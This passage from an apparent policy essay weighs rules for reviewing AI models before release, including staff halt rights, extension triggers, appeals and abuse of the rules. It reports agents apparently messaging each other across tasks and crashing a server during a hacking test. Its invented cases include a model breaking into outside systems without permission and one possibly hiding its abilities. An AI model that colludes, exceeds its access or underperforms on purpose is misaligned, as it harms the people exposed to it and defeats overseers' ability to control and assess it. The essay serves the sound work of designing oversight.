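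Toyota uses a similar system in its factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop the line. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that an employee could abuse this power to sabotage the project, but she expects the need for senior approval after the first hour to reduce that risk. Staff could instead be allowed only to request a halt, and managers required to answer quickly, but this would be too slow if a model could do serious damage within minutes.

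With the short limit, a company can let many people start a halt, as long as few can prolong it. If 500 employees can stop a training run and each does so wrongly once every five years, there will be 100 false halts a year. The run would lose about 1% of its time if each halt lasted an hour, and 27% if each lasted a day.

What happened at OpenAI in summer 2026 shows both the appeal and the limits of the idea. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed in May that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but didn't understand the significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later.

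Nobody can know whether a right to halt would have changed any of this. It would have made no difference in May, because nobody saw a reason to stop. By late June, one worried employee could have stopped the test despite the advice, and the company would then have had to explain why it should continue. But the warning signs are much clearer in hindsight, and an employee who stops an expensive test over what looks like a minor fault takes a personal risk.

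Anyone with the right to halt a release needs protection from retaliation. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where an employee who disagrees with a technical decision can have a three-person panel review it, ideally with no one from the employee's chain of command. She suggests allowing a representative to argue the case so that the employee stays anonymous, and allowing the employee to appeal.

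Before a release, a tester's written concern could work the same way. It would extend the review by perhaps two days if the tester also proposed a test. A longer extension would need the safety body's approval.

### Choices in an extension rule

The main choice is whether a trigger extends the review automatically or only permits someone to extend it. An automatic extension protects reviewers from pressure because they don't have to defend it, but it delays models whose results have an innocent explanation. A sensible compromise is to make the first extension automatic and short, and to require a vote for any later one.

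The length should depend on how much the trigger reveals. In the simple search model from earlier, with a discovery rate of 0.05 a day, a trigger that raises the chance of a serious flaw from 5% to 30% lengthens the best wait by

(1/0.05) × ln(0.30/0.05) ≈ 36 days

Two independent signals that raise the chance to 77% add about 55 days. At this discovery rate, an extension should last several weeks in total. A cap of 45 extra days lies between the two results. But no one knows the discovery rate for a real model, and if reviewers find hardly anything after the first month, the time is better spent building a new test.

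Requiring a larger majority for each renewal makes long delays harder, but the effect depends on whether members vote to extend the review or to release the model. On a board of five, any two members can end the review if extending it takes four votes, or prolong it if release takes four. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the second rule and would require a supermajority before a model moves to its next stage, which suits a project she considers extremely dangerous. For ordinary releases, a law could require the larger majority both to extend a review over an unproven doubt and to release a model with a proven fault.

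The burden of proof can shift in the same way. Before a trigger fires, the safety body should have to justify any delay. Once testers have confirmed a dangerous fault, the developer should have to show that it has fixed the fault. Hastings-Woodhouse would place the burden on developers from the start by requiring a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. She doubts that anyone can yet write a complete one for very advanced models, so her rule would delay their release, possibly for years.

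The default rule can also depend on the evidence. If time runs out while a concern is unproven, the developer could release the model with extra safeguards, but if testers have confirmed a serious fault, the developer would have to hold it. A single default for both cases would either allow developers to release models with known faults or let an indecisive board block a sound model.

Appeals have to be quick to be useful. If a court takes six weeks to review a 15-day extension, the extension will have ended before the developer can win. A panel of technical experts could decide within five days whether a trigger was met, because the question is narrow. Courts are better suited to reviewing refusals, which last long enough to justify a full hearing.

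The body should also publish each extension, with the trigger, the result and the expected end date. It can withhold the details of an attack until the developer has fixed the fault. Publishing the reasons makes it easier to notice if the body treats similar models differently. However, an announcement may move the company's share price, which gives the company another reason to argue with the testers. Publishing the start and end dates of every review would make a single extension less alarming.

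### An invented rule and three models

The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers. A body of five members has 30 days to review a model and fixes its tests on the first day. It uses four triggers:

| Trigger | Measurement | Fires if | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability | 40 break-in tasks the model has not seen | The true success rate could plausibly be 40% or more | 15 more days |
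| Weak safeguards | 200 forbidden requests, disguised by skilled attackers | More than 5% receive a harmful answer | 15 more days |
| Unauthorised action | 3,000 long tasks with tools | The model enters one outside system without permission | 15 more days |
| Missing material | Models and records listed on the first day | The developer has not delivered all of them by day 10 | The clock stops until it does |

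The first extension is automatic, the second needs three votes and the third needs four. There can't be a fourth, so the review ends by day 75, not counting days when the clock is stopped. For every extension, the body must name a test that could settle the matter, and the extension ends early if the model passes it. If testers have confirmed a serious fault, the body can refuse the release until a repaired version passes, and the developer can appeal to a court.

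Suppose a sound model gives harmful answers to 3% of disguised requests, well below the limit of 5%. In the test it answers 11 of 200, or 5.5%. A result at least that high would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The trigger fires, and testers try another 600 requests, of which the model answers 19. The combined rate is 30 out of 800, or 3.8%, so the extension ends after four days and the developer releases the model on day 34.

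Most sound models would have no delay. If each of the three tests wrongly triggered an extension for 4% of sound models, independently of the others, about 12% of sound models would get an extension. Even if every extension lasted the full 15 days, the average delay would be 1.7 days per sound model, compared with 15 days under a fixed 45-day window.

Suppose a flawed model breaks into an outside system about once in 2,000 long tasks. Testers who run 3,000 of these tasks have a 78% chance of seeing it happen at least once. In this example, they see it on day 22. During the automatic extension, they recreate the situation and find that the model breaks in during 30% of runs. The developer retrains the model and delivers a repaired version on day 41, and the members vote for a second extension to test it.

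The repaired model completes 300 runs of the same situation without a break-in, so its break-in rate there is probably below 1%, at least a thirtyfold improvement. If all the break-ins came from situations like this one, the overall rate has fallen from 1 in 2,000 to less than 1 in 60,000. Testers also repeat the other tests in case the repair has broken something else. On day 60, the body lets the developer release the model in stages.

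There was also a 22% chance that no break-in would occur in the first 30 days, in which case the flawed model would have been released on schedule.

The third model's result is ambiguous. It completes 14 of the 40 break-in tasks, or 35%. With so few tasks, the true rate could be from about 20% to 50%, so the trigger fires. The testers add 40 more tasks, and the model completes 30 of the 80 in total, or 37.5%. The plausible range still reaches almost 50%.

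The members vote three to two for a second extension. Testers briefly train the model on correct answers in case it was hiding its abilities, but the score hardly changes. The testers would need roughly 1,400 tasks to distinguish a true rate of 37.5% from the limit of 40%. Nobody can write that many in 15 days, and no one proposes a better test, so the members cannot grant a third extension. On day 60, the developer releases the model with the safeguards meant for a model above the limit, such as limiting its hacking functions to customers the developer has checked.

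The second extension was probably a waste of time. The body could have imposed the stricter safeguards on day 45, once it was clear that the model was too close to the limit for the available tests to show whether it had crossed it. OpenAI similarly tightened controls on GPT-6 Astra before deciding whether the model had reached the Critical level.

### How people could abuse the rule

A company could try to win over the reviewers. The automatic first extension makes this harder, because a failed test extends the review even if the board favors the company. But the board could still choose an easy test for ending the extension, or accept a weak repair. If developers can choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor that often extends reviews will lose customers. Having every developer pay a fee into a common fund, and having the agency assign auditors, would remove much of the incentive to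 avoid extensions. A second group could also repeat any test that clears a model after a failure.

Political misuse is harder to prevent. Under the hypothetical rule, officials can't extend a review merely because they dislike a company, since the tests and limits are the same for everyone. They also can't delay a model beyond day 75 over an unproven doubt. But they may have other powers, such as the export controls they used against Claude Fable 5. Sexton considers GPT-5.5 about as capable as Fable and asks whether a reported jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would have led to the same order. An extension rule would offer little protection unless Congress also required emergency orders to meet a published standard.

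Officials can also show favouritism by failing to act. A government that wants to help a particular company could ignore a trigger, or leave a seat on the board empty so that no vote reaches a majority. The rule should therefore require the body to disclose any trigger that fires, even if it decides not to act, and should count a missing vote as a vote for the default.

Developers could game the thresholds by training a model on tasks much like those in the test. Keeping the tasks secret makes this harder, though a company that goes through many reviews will learn what to expect. A developer could also withdraw a model after a bad result and resubmit it, so the body should pool old and new results unless the developer has really changed the model. The body should compare each small upgrade with the last fully reviewed version, as with cooling-off periods.

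If reviewers could add to the list of required material later, they too could game the rule, by stopping the clock whenever they wanted more time. The invented rule therefore requires them to write the list on the first day. But they will sometimes discover that they need a record nobody thought of, so one later request, as in merger control, would be a reasonable exception.

The cap is the main protection against endless renewal, but reviewers could get around it by opening a new review of the same model under another name. The 75 days should therefore cover all reviews of a model, and restart only if the developer substantially changes it. Reviewers under pressure could also describe a doubt as a confirmed fault, because a refusal has no end date. A fault should count as confirmed only if a second team can reproduce it from the first team's written instructions.
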